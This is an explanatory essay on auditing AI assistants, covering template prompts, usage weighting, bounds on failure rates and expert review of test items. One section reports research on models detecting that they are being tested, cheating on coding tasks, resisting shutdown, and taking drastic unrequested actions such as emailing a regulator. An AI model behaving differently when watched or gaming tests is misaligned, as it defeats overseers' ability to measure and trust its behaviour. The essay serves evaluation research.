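$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o \left|p_o^m - p_o^f\right|, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o \left(p_o^m - p_o^f\right), \qquad \text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o \left(p_o^s - p_o^a\right),$$

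where p_o^s is the probability of the gender that holds most jobs in the occupation and p_o^a that of the other. Suppose a model always writes about women for the 20 mostly female occupations and about men for the rest. It scores 1 on neutrality, the worst possible result despite the name. It scores 0 on skew, because the two halves cancel out, and 1 on stereotype.

Scores on the short test were a poor guide to scores on the longer tasks. Across the three measures and three tasks, the rank correlations between the two ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. The short test could be run on only seven models, because the providers of the other two, GPT-4 and Mixtral, didn't reveal next-word probabilities. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so these results can't rule out a moderate relationship. They do show that the short test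 is a bad way to choose a model. The model that scored as least biased on the short test was not the least biased on the longer task in any of the nine comparisons, while a random guess would have been right about once.

Results on one longer task didn't predict results on another either. Averaged over the three measures, the correlations between pairs of tasks were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. A model that avoided stereotypes in bedtime stories didn't necessarily avoid them in user profiles.

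The prompts for the longer tasks were also templates with a slot for the occupation, so the slot can't explain the difference between the short test and the others. A more likely reason is that hardly anyone wants a language model to finish the phrase "accountant is", which is a different task from writing a story. Lum and colleagues say they didn't validate their longer tasks for realism, and their models, which include Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM, are now old. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the 12% applies to tasks the ten templates leave out, such as planning how to clean a whole bathroom.

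### Whether a model can tell a test from real use

An artificial-looking prompt may allow a model to detect that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. This worries auditors because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a user. If an assistant gives more warnings during an audit than in real use, for example, the audit will underestimate its failure rate.

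*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to measure a model's awareness that it is being tested. The first is to count how often the model writes that it suspects a test. This gives a lower bound, because a model can suspect a test without writing so. In the second, a model sees two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and picks the more realistic one. The share of pairs in which it picks the audit is the *realism win rate*. A judge that couldn't tell the transcripts apart would pick the audit about half the time. This measure is probably closer to an upper bound on awareness, because a model told to look for a test may find signs that it would otherwise have ignored.

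The realism win rate depends heavily on the judge and on how the auditor presents the pair. Menon, in *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, found that judges favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the audit from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Claude Opus 4.5. When the same judges rated transcripts one at a time, every audit scored below every real conversation, which implies a win rate of zero. Yet when transcripts were paired in balanced order, Sonnet 4.5 still picked the audit in 28% to 45% of cases. Menon tested only ten audits and ten real conversations, but the results are good reason to distrust the absolute value of any win rate. Comparisons between two kinds of audit are safer if the judge is the same and the order is balanced.

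### What happened when audits became more realistic

Most of this research uses Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and tests another model over many turns. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results when the other model runs a program or opens a file.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) describes tests of whether a model would cheat on a programming task that it couldn't complete honestly. Giving the auditor real standing instructions, descriptions of software tools, and program code raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

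Real materials helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In a test of whether a model would resist being shut down, the win rate stayed near zero with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%.

Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft several versions of each message and revise them using criticism from a copy of the model under test. The copy then chose the most realistic version. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Each model judged its own audits, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still pick out the audit more than nine times in ten. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports that a generator of realistic user messages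 made the opening prompt of an audit more realistic, but not the transcript as a whole. A newer approach, in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), starts the audit from a transcript of a real coding session.

Better materials can therefore make an audit harder to tell from real use, at least in programming. It is less clear whether they change how the model behaves. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. But Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) found in *Audit tools of the trade* that giving the auditor real program code reduced cheating. The average cheating score, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and tested model and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs had almost no cheating to reduce.

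In the same study, cheating scores depended on what the auditor had read as well as on the model under test, which makes it doubtful that models cheat less in realistic settings. When the auditor could read transcripts of the tested model's earlier attempts at a similar benchmark, cheating scores rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the increase, probably because it gave the auditor ideas for setting up a situation that invites cheating. Realism ratings mostly moved by no more than 0.6 points on a ten-point scale when the auditor had the code.

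Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that making their audits more realistic changed what the audits tested. The scenarios became more gradual and less blatant, and scores for worrying behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's earlier failures had come largely from drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic scenarios no longer provoked them.

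These studies involve long sessions, mostly in programming, so their figures don't transfer to one-line questions about drain cleaner. A single short question contains far fewer signs that it is a test, although Chalkidis's ranking suggests that even one templated prompt can look artificial. Audit results are also distorted less if the model is just as likely to take users' questions for tests. Kissane and colleagues found that judges often mistook real but harmful requests for tests. An assistant that treats every question about drain cleaner and bleach as a possible test will give auditors and users the same careful answer.

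### Why auditors still use templates

An audit doesn't always need to resemble ordinary use. Mixing drain cleaner with bleach is dangerous even if few people ask about it, and a sample of real questions may not include it. With templates, the auditor can ask every question about every product.

Templates also make comparisons easier to interpret. If the assistant gives the warning for bleach but not for a solvent, and the two prompts differ only in the product's name, the rest of the wording can't be the reason. Two synthetic prompts would also differ in tone, length and detail, so the auditor would need many for each product to average those differences out. The advantage depends on keeping the slot simple. Chalkidis's pairs of prompts were harder to compare because their slot text had to express an opinion as well as name a topic.

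An audit made from templates is also easier to repeat and extend. Anyone with the ten templates and the list of 400 products can rebuild the 4,000 prompts exactly, and can ask the same ten questions about a product released later. An auditor can also resend saved synthetic prompts, but needs the model that wrote them to add a product in the same style. Readers can check ten templates in a minute and object to a leading question, but few will read thousands of synthetic prompts.

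More realistic methods can also drift away from what the auditor set out to test. In the experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the audits followed their original instructions less closely as they became more realistic, most of all with GPT-5.5. When suggesting improvements, GPT-5.5 took the purpose of the test into account in only about 9% of its comments, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Fixed templates avoid this drift, although they may be designed to test the wrong thing from the start.

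Whether to use templates therefore depends on what the audit is meant to show. They are well suited to showing that an assistant omits warnings more often for solvents than for bleach, but not to estimating how often it omits them in real use. To make templates less artificial, an auditor could copy Chalkidis's ranking on a small scale. This would involve mixing some of the filled templates with questions from chat logs, asking a few people which ones a real person typed, and rewriting the templates they identify as fake.

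## Estimating behaviour in real use from an audit's results

An auditor who has only answers to template prompts can still begin to estimate the failure rate in real use if they know how often people ask each kind of question. Software testers faced the same problem long before chatbots. A tester who tries every function of a telephone system equally often learns little about how often customers will hit a fault, because customers use a few functions constantly and others hardly ever.

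### Weighting by use

John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs, described the standard solution, the *operational profile*, in 1993. It lists the tasks people use a piece of software for, with the probability of each, and testers divide their test cases in the same proportions. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives the example of a call-forwarding service, adapted from a real AT&T project. The testers gave 85 of their 500 test cases (17%) to handling fax calls. Within each task, they chose details such as whether the call went to a local number with equal probability.

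The invented audit gave every template the same 2,000 answers. The auditor doesn't have to collect them again, because weighting the results afterwards gives the same kind of average:

$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Here w_k is the share of real requests that are of kind k, and f_k is the failure rate for that kind. Five of the ten templates ask directly about safety, and the assistant omits the warning in 4% of its answers to them. The other five ask what to buy, and there the rate is 20%. The audit's 12% is simply the midpoint. If a quarter of the real requests that the templates cover are about safety and three quarters are about buying, the estimate becomes

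$$0.25 \times 4\% + 0.75 \times 20\% = 16\%.$$

The shares don't have to be exact. Moving ten percentage points of use from safety to buying raises the estimated failure rate by only 1.6 points, because the two failure rates are 16 points apart. An auditor who knows only that buying makes up between 50% and 90% of these requests can report a range of 12% to 18.4%. The spread among templates adds uncertainty of about 4.4 points either side of the 16% estimate. That is less than the earlier 6.6 points because the templates within each kind are fairly similar.

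Counting every product in a catalogue equally distorts the average in the same way. As a separate example, suppose that 80% of the questions are about 20 of the 400 products, and that the assistant omits the warning in 2.5% of answers about those 20 and 12.5% of answers about the rest. The average across products is 12%, but the average across questions is 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 12.5% = 4.5%.

Such uneven weights make the estimate less precise. If use is split evenly among the 20 popular products, and evenly among the other 380, the weighted average is about as precise as an equal average over 31 products (1 divided by the sum of the squared weights). Differences between products, which add little uncertainty to an equal average over 400, would then add a good deal.

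The auditor also can't multiply the shares for products by the shares for kinds of request, because people ask different things about different products. They may ask mainly about the price of washing powder but about the safety of drain cleaner. A full profile would need a share for each of the 800 combinations, and none of the usage statistics described below is that detailed.

Musa's testers could test critical tasks more than the profile called for. Auditors can likewise thoroughly test a rare but dangerous combination, such as drain cleaner and bleach, and still give it a small weight in the final average because it is rare in real use.

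### Requests that no template expresses

The 16% applies only to requests that some template expresses. Suppose the uncovered ones, such as requests to plan a whole bathroom clean, make up 40% of the target population, and let u be their failure rate. Then

$$F = 0.6 \times 16\% + 0.4 \times u = 9.6\% + 0.4u.$$

The audit contains no information about u, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall failure rate therefore lies between 9.6% and 49.6%.

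The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of reasoning into a field called *partial identification*. His book *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) considers a researcher who draws people at random but can't observe the outcome for some of them. If a share m of the outcomes is missing and the rate among the rest is p, the overall rate must lie between (1 − m)p and (1 − m)p + m. That range is always m wide. In the audit, the missing outcomes are the answers to requests that nobody sent, and the range is 40 percentage points wide.

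William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similar worst-case treatment of survey non-response in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran thought the results too wide to be useful, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026). Manski replies to such complaints that a wide range honestly describes what the data can support. A larger sample reduces statistical imprecision but does not remove an identification problem such as this 40-point range.

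An auditor can narrow the range of estimates for real use by making assumptions. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

| Assumption about the uncovered 40% | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% to 49.6% |
| They fail no more often than the worst template (26%) | 9.6% to 20.0% |
| They fail as often as covered requests (16%) | 16.0% |

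Anyone who publishes 16% as the rate for all users is making the last assumption, even if they don't say so. That assumption is hard to defend here because requests that fit no template are likely to differ from the others in length and subject, and perhaps in how likely they are to prompt a warning.

Even the first row holds only if real questions about safety and buying fail as often as the templates on those subjects, and a change of wording can change the result. It also leaves out sampling error in the 16%, which would widen the range by 2.6 points at each end.

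### What 100 real requests add

The auditor can replace the worst case by observing some of the missing outcomes. Suppose they draw 100 requests at random from the uncovered part, send them to the assistant, and find that 15 of the answers omit the warning. The estimate of u is 15%, and

$$F = 0.6 \times 16\% + 0.4 \times 15\% = 15.6\%.$$

The standard error of the 15% is 3.6 points, and that of the 16% is 1.6. Each counts in proportion to its share of use, so the standard error of the total is

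$$\sqrt{(0.6 \times 1.6)^2 + (0.4 \times 3.6)^2} \approx 1.7$$

points. The 95% interval is 15.6% plus or minus about 3.5 points, or 12.1% to 19.1%. A hundred answers have reduced a range of 40 points to one of 7.

Survey researchers call this *double sampling*. In 1946 Hansen and Hurwitz proposed following up a cheap postal survey by interviewing in person a random sample of the people who hadn't replied. They assumed that everyone in the follow-up would answer. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and applies worst-case bounds to whoever is still missing. Auditors will need such bounds too, because some real requests refer to a photo or an earlier conversation that the log doesn't contain. If 10 of the 100 requests were unusable for this reason, the estimate would become a range 0.4 ×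 10 = 4 points wide, before accounting for sampling error.

The method also requires that an outcome not depend on which round of data collection captured it, which Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. The auditor therefore needs to use the same access route and scoring rules in both rounds. If the provider replaces the model between rounds, the estimate combines data from different assistants.

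To find 100 uncovered requests, the auditor would have to sort through about 250 real ones. Sending the other 150 to the assistant would check whether the templates' 16% holds for questions in users' own words. The 250 requests alone would give an estimate with an interval of about 4.5 points each way, without any assumption about wording. The 20,000 template answers narrow that margin by only a point, but they are still useful for comparing products and kinds of question, for which 250 requests are far too few.

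### Where the shares can come from

Musa thought the frequencies were usually easy to find, because a company could take them from an earlier release or from the business case for a new product. An outside auditor has neither and has to build the profile from published sources.

The provider has the best data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) used an automated process to classify a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025. The figure of roughly 2% for purchasable products comes from this study. But the size of that category depends heavily on its definition. A question about unblocking a sink, for example, might count as shopping, household advice or neither. Baqué (2025) reports that the research firm Sensor Tower classed 10% of requests as commerce-related at the end of June 2025.

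OpenAI now publishes regular statistics under the name Signals. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the first release drew on 100,000 conversations with identifying details removed. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that writing had fallen from 34% of requests in July 2024 to 21% by October 2026, when practical advice was the largest category at 28.1%. A usage profile therefore needs a date, just as a failure rate does. Revisions to the statistics also matter. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) notes that requests for information increased less than earlier figures had indicated.

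The statistics cover only the consumer plans, as *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) explains. They are also not broken down in a way that suits a product audit. *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (OpenAI, 2026), released the same month, divides use at work into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries, but these categories don't help separate questions about safety from questions about what to buy.

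Donated chats allow researchers to choose their own categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with the OpenAI study, analyses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Uses such as religion and earning money online stood out when the researchers drew topics from the conversations, but were lost in generic categories when they used a fixed list. An auditor's list of ten questions could hide local needs in the same way. However, donors choose to take part, so they may not be typical even of their own countries.

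What people ask about also varies with how long they have used the service. Participants' histories in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) show that they started with a few subjects and gradually added others, including health and mental health. A profile drawn mostly from new users would therefore give too little weight to questions about medicines.

Public logs are free to use, but the share of conversations devoted to each kind of task can vary erratically from month to month. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that writing often made up between a third and a half of monthly conversations in one public log during 2023 and early 2024, but 53.7% in November 2023. Some of this variation probably reflects who was using the logged service that month. A log that covers several services can also have few conversations from a particular one. One analysis in *ShareChat* (2025) includes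 101,989 conversations with ChatGPT but only 946 with Claude.

Surveys reach people who would never donate a chat, but they usually count people rather than requests. Baqué cites one in which 43% of 2,237 online shoppers used AI search tools at least once a day. Everyone surveyed had used AI or voice search in the past three months, so the figure is a poor guide to shoppers in general, and it doesn't measure how many of their questions concerned safety.

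With sources this uneven, the auditor would do better to calculate the failure rate under several plausible usage profiles than to pick one. If the rate stays between 12% and 18% under all of them, estimating the share of each type of request more precisely would add little. The share of requests the audit didn't cover deserves the most attention, because the larger it is, the wider the range of possible failure rates.

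### Audits that start from real conversations

Providers can avoid most of this work by testing on their own traffic. A random sample of conversations contains each kind of request in roughly the proportion it has in real use, so the sample doesn't need reweighting.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of the matched-application method on chatbots. The researchers took real ChatGPT prompts and generated answers as if the user had a different name. They replayed only the first message of each conversation, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else next. One prompt asked for "5" projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of educational and engineering projects varied with the name, but the difference vanished when the researchers replaced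 "5" with "some".

A judge model found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers to random English prompts. The rate varied widely between tasks, and for the oldest model it exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. The researchers sorted prompts into 66 common tasks to find such differences, but those tasks covered only about a third of all prompts. Even a company with complete logs can leave much of its users' activity uncovered when it works from a list of tasks.

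*Deployment simulation*, which OpenAI researchers described in July 2026, does not use the list to estimate overall rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. An unreleased OpenAI model then wrote the next answer, and judge models checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to test the predicted rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

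The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases where a fault's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. This comparison covers only the faults that the usual test includes. The method did less well against a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 faults, but no more accurate on average.

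The simulation's worst error was on a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the test setup and the live service, and little came from changes in what people asked. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An auditor who uses real questions can therefore still get inaccurate estimates by sending them through the wrong access route or without the usual web search.

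Outsiders can use the same method with a public log of conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. The predicted rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions from the public log also correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

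Predictions like these are too rough for the invented audit. A factor of 2.44 in either direction from 15.6% would give a range of 6.4% to 38%, nearly as wide as the range if nothing were known about the uncovered requests. The factor might be smaller for a fault as common as a missing warning, since most of OpenAI's categories were much rarer, but someone would have to measure it.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026) also uses public records but does not try to estimate how often behaviours occur in real use. A language model chooses where to cut a real programming session. A second model then plays the user for up to three more exchanges and steers the session towards a chosen temptation, such as a colleague's password left in a nearby file. The researchers ran 900 audits, covering 100 sessions, three temptations and three models.

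A judge model preferred the continued sessions to other real sessions in 42% of comparisons, almost the same as the 43% for the original sessions. For audits written from scratch, the figure was 29%. The models misbehaved in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending mainly on the temptation the researchers had added, so these rates don't measure how often such behaviour happens in ordinary work. A product auditor could use the same approach to test how a model responds when a user mentions bleach halfway through a real conversation about cleaning. To estimate how often that response occurs in real use, the auditor would also need to know how often users mention bleach in such conversations.

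### Private data and outside auditors

The most realistic tests use conversations that only the provider can see, and privacy rules limit which of these can be included. Williams and colleagues used chats only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. People asking whether two medicines are safe together may be especially likely to use a Temporary Chat, or may attach a photo of the label. If the assistant handles such requests worse than others, the remaining chats will give too low an estimate of how often it fails, and a larger sample won't correct this.

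A random sample also tends to miss rare, dangerous failures, because one that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then reweighting the results to correct for this, but that helps only if someone can guess which conversations are risky.

Eloundou and colleagues' privacy method could give outside auditors a larger role. Human reviewers in that study saw only public chats, which the researchers used to develop and check the judge model's instructions. The judge model then read the private chats and returned totals and short descriptions. An outside auditor could write rules for spotting a missing warning, test them on a public log, and ask the provider to apply them to last month's questions about household products. The provider would need to return only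 each kind of request's share of the total and its failure rate.

The auditor would still have to trust the provider's sample and filters, but could check the scoring by having both sides run the same rules on the same public conversations and comparing the totals.

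## How experts review selected items

Weighting can correct for questions that appear too often in an audit, but not for faulty items. A template may give away what is being tested, the auditor may have copied the wrong warning from a label, or the judge model may have misread an answer. Finding these errors often requires human review, which is slow. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a plan for testing whether language models treat Iraq's social groups equally, allows for 25 judgments an hour. At that rate, having two people score each of the invented audit's 20,000 answers would take 1,600 hours of work. The auditor therefore has to decide which items people will review and what to ask about them.

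### What to ask a reviewer

Narrow questions are more useful than asking whether an item is good or bad, because a reviewer who only calls an item "bad" hasn't told the auditor what to fix. Narrow questions also show what kind of reviewer the auditor needs.

| Question | In the invented audit | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Could a real person send this prompt? | Would somebody with a blocked sink ask this? | Users |
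| Does it test the stated fault? | Does the question leave room for the bleach warning without asking for it? | The audit's purpose, and some subject knowledge |
| Is the reference answer right? | Is "never mix with bleach" the main warning on this label? | The subject |
| Is the score right? | Does "keep away from other cleaners" count as the warning? | The scoring rules, and the subject if the wording is unusual |
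| How serious is the fault? | What could happen to a user who didn't get the warning? | The subject and users |

A chemist can check the warning but may not know how people describe a blocked sink, which a retailer's helpline worker probably knows without knowing which solvents give off toxic gas. Knowledge of users can be very local. In the Iraqi project, a reviewer noticed that the description "of no known tribal affiliation", which looks neutral to an outsider, carries a stigma in Iraq.

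Combining review questions loses information. Reviewers for *Simulating Organized Group Behavior* (2026) had to say in one answer whether a test question was reasonable and whether it avoided giving away the correct response, so a "no" could mean that the question was unreasonable, that it gave away the response, or both.

The order of the review questions also matters. In *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, reviewers first judge the surface quality of a question without its source material. They then see the material and judge whether the question tests the intended knowledge. A product auditor could likewise show reviewers the prompt alone, then the label and the answer. Otherwise, a vague question about drain cleaner may look clear to reviewers who have already read the warning about bleach.

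### Which items to review

| Selection | What it supports | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of all answers | An estimate of how often the judge model is wrong across the whole audit | Rare faults and small product groups |
| Sample stratified by template and product type | Comparisons between templates and product types, and an overall estimate after weighting | Differences within a group that the auditor didn't think to separate |
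| Flagged answers only | The share of flags that are right | Failures that the judge model missed |
| Answers on which two judge models disagree | A cheap way to find borderline answers and unclear rules | Errors that both models make |
| Hand-picked answers | Proof that a fault exists, and material for training reviewers | How common the fault is |

Flagged answers contain most of the interesting failures, but reviewing only those answers can only lower the measured failure rate, because reviewers can remove false alarms but can't find failures the judge model missed. Suppose reviewers read all 2,400 flagged answers in the invented audit and find that 400 do contain the warning. The measured failure rate falls from 12% to 10%. But if 2% of the 17,600 unflagged answers lack the warning, the judge model missed 352 failures and the true rate is 11.8%.

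*Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a check with a similar limit. An expert rescored 50 prompts and answers that the researchers had kept for their test. A judge model had given 41 of the answers at least 80 points, and the expert gave 35 of those 41 at least 80 as well. This is fairly good evidence that high scores in the final set are sound, but it can't show how many good items the researchers discarded, because the expert didn't see any discarded items.

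Disagreements between models are easy to find, but relying on them also misses errors that the models share. Under the procedure in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), people review an item if either of two models gives it fewer than 7 points out of 10, or if the models differ significantly. They never see an item that both models wrongly approve. For *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), the researchers automatically removed every question on which three judge models disagreed, rather than having a person settle the disagreement.

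Stratified samples include a wider range of items, but only from the set they are drawn from. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) checked its judge model on 198 answers, a 5% sample spread across subjects and user attributes. All 198 came from GPT-4o mini, so the check doesn't show whether the judge is as accurate on other models' answers.

In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) combined a review of flagged items with a stratified sample. Their 959 multiple-choice questions test whether a true statement about the wrong year, place or person misleads a model. They started with 1,100 draft questions and had two language models look for faults. One model flagged 118 questions and the other 239, with 91 in common, for a total of 266. A person read all 266 and judged 155 of them, more than half, to be false alarms, then excluded 64 and set 47 aside for revision or further checks.

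The researchers then drew 150 questions from the finished main set, including ones that neither model had flagged. Six people who had not helped to write the questions reviewed them, with two reviewers per question, and both reviewers passed 149 of the 150. The faulty question came from a group that the researchers had sampled heavily, taking 50 of its 192 questions, compared with 15 of 200 in some other groups. One faulty question in 150 is 0.67%, but weighting each group by its real size lowers the estimate for the whole set to 0.4%.

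Reviewers had instructions to assume that the source facts were correct, so the 149 passes are good evidence that the questions follow the intended design, but not that the reference answers are true. If reviewers in the invented audit also accepted the auditor's copy of each warning, they could pass every item for a product whose warning the auditor had copied wrongly.

### Reviewing templates or filled prompts

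A reviewer can read the ten templates in a few minutes, and correcting one of them corrects 400 prompts. By reading a whole set of templates, a reviewer can also find faults that aren't visible in any single prompt, such as all ten questions being about children.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily tried this on 58 test items in 25 template groups. Most template groups contained prompts that differed only in the social group they mentioned, so a difference between the answers would suggest unequal treatment. Alseelawi passed one template group and marked the other 24 for correction. The items were trial material written before the guidelines were finished, and a single failed check was enough to mark a template group, so the result isn't a typical error rate.

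The kinds of fault are more informative than the number of faults. Five of the 25 groups were supposed to include a version in Iraqi dialect, so dialect coverage appeared to be 20%. But the dialect versions were bracketed placeholders that the project's automated checks had counted as real text, so the actual coverage was zero.

Three prompts included an instruction to do what the test was meant to observe, such as presenting both sides. A template in the invented audit would have the same fault if it ended with "and tell me about any dangers". All three pairs of prompts that tested for refusals involved an outsider asking about a community's internal disputes, so they could show only how models handle that kind of question.

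*CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,427 questions about Indian police reports, American consumer complaints and hospital notes. Three reviewers checked each template together with its variants, the source records, the database query and the answer it produced. They could approve the whole family of templates, ask for a rewrite or remove it. Depending on the type of record, they kept 88.0% to 94.5% of templates, some after revision.

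The reviewers were language-processing researchers who had short introductions to law, medicine and consumer finance. This background is enough to check whether a query returns the stated answer, but it prepared them less well to judge whether a doctor would ask the question, even though the guidelines also asked them to assess realism. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing templates doesn't guarantee that every filled-in question is free of errors.

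Reviewers can miss errors in a template. For example, a reviewer who is thinking of a painkiller might approve "How much [product] should I take?" without noticing that it can also produce "How much drain cleaner should I take?" In the invented audit, the auditor should have people review all ten templates and then some filled prompts from each, including prompts for the products least like the one the auditor had in mind.

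### Independent ratings and disagreements

Two reviewers are most useful if neither can influence the other. Each should rate the items alone, without seeing the other's ratings, the judge model's verdict or the name of the assistant that wrote the answer. The auditor measures agreement on these first ratings before the reviewers discuss their differences or pass them to a third person, a step called *adjudication*.

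In MisleadQA, the two reviewers of one question disagreed about whether its "Jamie Elliott" was the "James Harry Elliott" in the accompanying text. A third person confirmed that the question was faulty. The researchers changed the question's final verdict but still counted the disagreement in their agreement figure. Leaving out disputed items would make any review look more reliable than it was.

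Common measures of agreement can mislead when nearly all items receive the same verdict. Aljumaily reviewed the 25 Iraqi template groups without seeing Alseelawi's verdicts, and passed 4, marked 20 for correction and rejected 1. The two gave the same verdict on 19 groups, or 76%. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement expected if each had handed out the same numbers of verdicts at random:

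$$p_e = \frac{1 \times 4 + 24 \times 20 + 0 \times 1}{25^2} \approx 0.774, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.76 - 0.774}{1 - 0.774} \approx -0.06.$$

Kappa is near zero here mostly because both reviewers almost always chose "correct this", which left little room to show agreement beyond chance. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, is 0.73 for the same verdicts. Wang and colleagues reported only the raw percentage for MisleadQA because nearly every judgment was a "yes". An auditor should publish the counts so that readers can calculate the measure they prefer.

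Agreement on individual questions is more useful than agreement on the overall verdict. The two Iraqi reviewers agreed every time on whether a dialect version was only a placeholder, but 47% of the time on whether an item was natural. So an auditor can have one person check for placeholders but needs several to judge naturalness.

Some disagreements come from the review form rather than the items. Aljumaily's first review was unusable because the form allowed a reviewer to pass a group while marking some of its checks as failed, which happened for nine groups. The project replaced the form, and Aljumaily reviewed the same items again. Other disagreements are about a whole type of test. Aljumaily thought, for example, that naming two groups in an ambiguous question was itself a hint. The project recorded this as an open dispute instead of having one reviewer overrule the other.

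### Why agreement does not prove validity

Reviewers can agree and all be wrong, or agree because most items are easy. Tang and Qu (2026) measured the second problem in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using an English benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is meant to sound acceptable and the other not. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs. In 19 pairs, at most half of the judges chose the sentence labeled acceptable, so the benchmark's label was doubtful.

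A reviewer who approved every label without reading it would agree with the majority on about 95% of the pairs but find none of the 19 doubtful labels. Language models came close to this when they picked the better sentence in each pair. They agreed with the majority of people 93.7% to 95.3% of the time but found only 9% to 20% of the doubtful labels. A single person agreed with the majority only 86.9% of the time but found 47% of the doubtful labels. The shares of doubtful labels found are rough because there were only 19. In a larger Quebec French set with 112 doubtful labels, the models found 38% to 46% and a single person found 50%, a much smaller gap.

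Tang and Qu also tested the effect of deleting the pairs that a model flags. Among pairs with sound labels, ten other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the flagged pairs than on the rest. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the ten models' average score by 5.6 points but barely changed their ranking. Deleting the same number of pairs at random did not change the average.

This suggests that automatic removal, as in the science benchmark, can make a test too easy. In a product audit, the misspelt and half-finished questions that a filter removes may be the ones the assistant handles worst. The auditor should have a person look at flagged prompts before deleting them.

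Agreement also depends on the scoring rules. To score answers for CIPHER, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used a judge model with lenient instructions. If the correct answer was a list of two records, the judge was told to accept a list that contained one of them and two wrong ones. On a sample of 750 answers, the judge's verdicts matched those of two researchers with a kappa of 0.91. The researchers were presumably about as lenient as the judge, so the high agreement doesn't mean that the accepted answers were correct. The benchmark's main score also depends on how closely the wording matches the reference answer, which reduces the effect of the lenient judging.

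### Doctors in a mental-health audit

Medical experts had several roles in an August 2026 audit of nine chatbots, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). A language model played 30 kinds of user, such as somebody with depression who wants to rely on the chatbot emotionally. Each kind of user talked to each chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A judge model scored the replies for risks such as reinforcing a delusion or ignoring signs of self-harm.

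The researchers instructed the simulated user to seek concerning replies, and a conversation could end as soon as one appeared. Their finding that concerning behaviour was widespread therefore doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. They call the results a "risk floor" for mental-health conversations, but a test designed to draw out bad replies can easily overstate how often ordinary users receive them.

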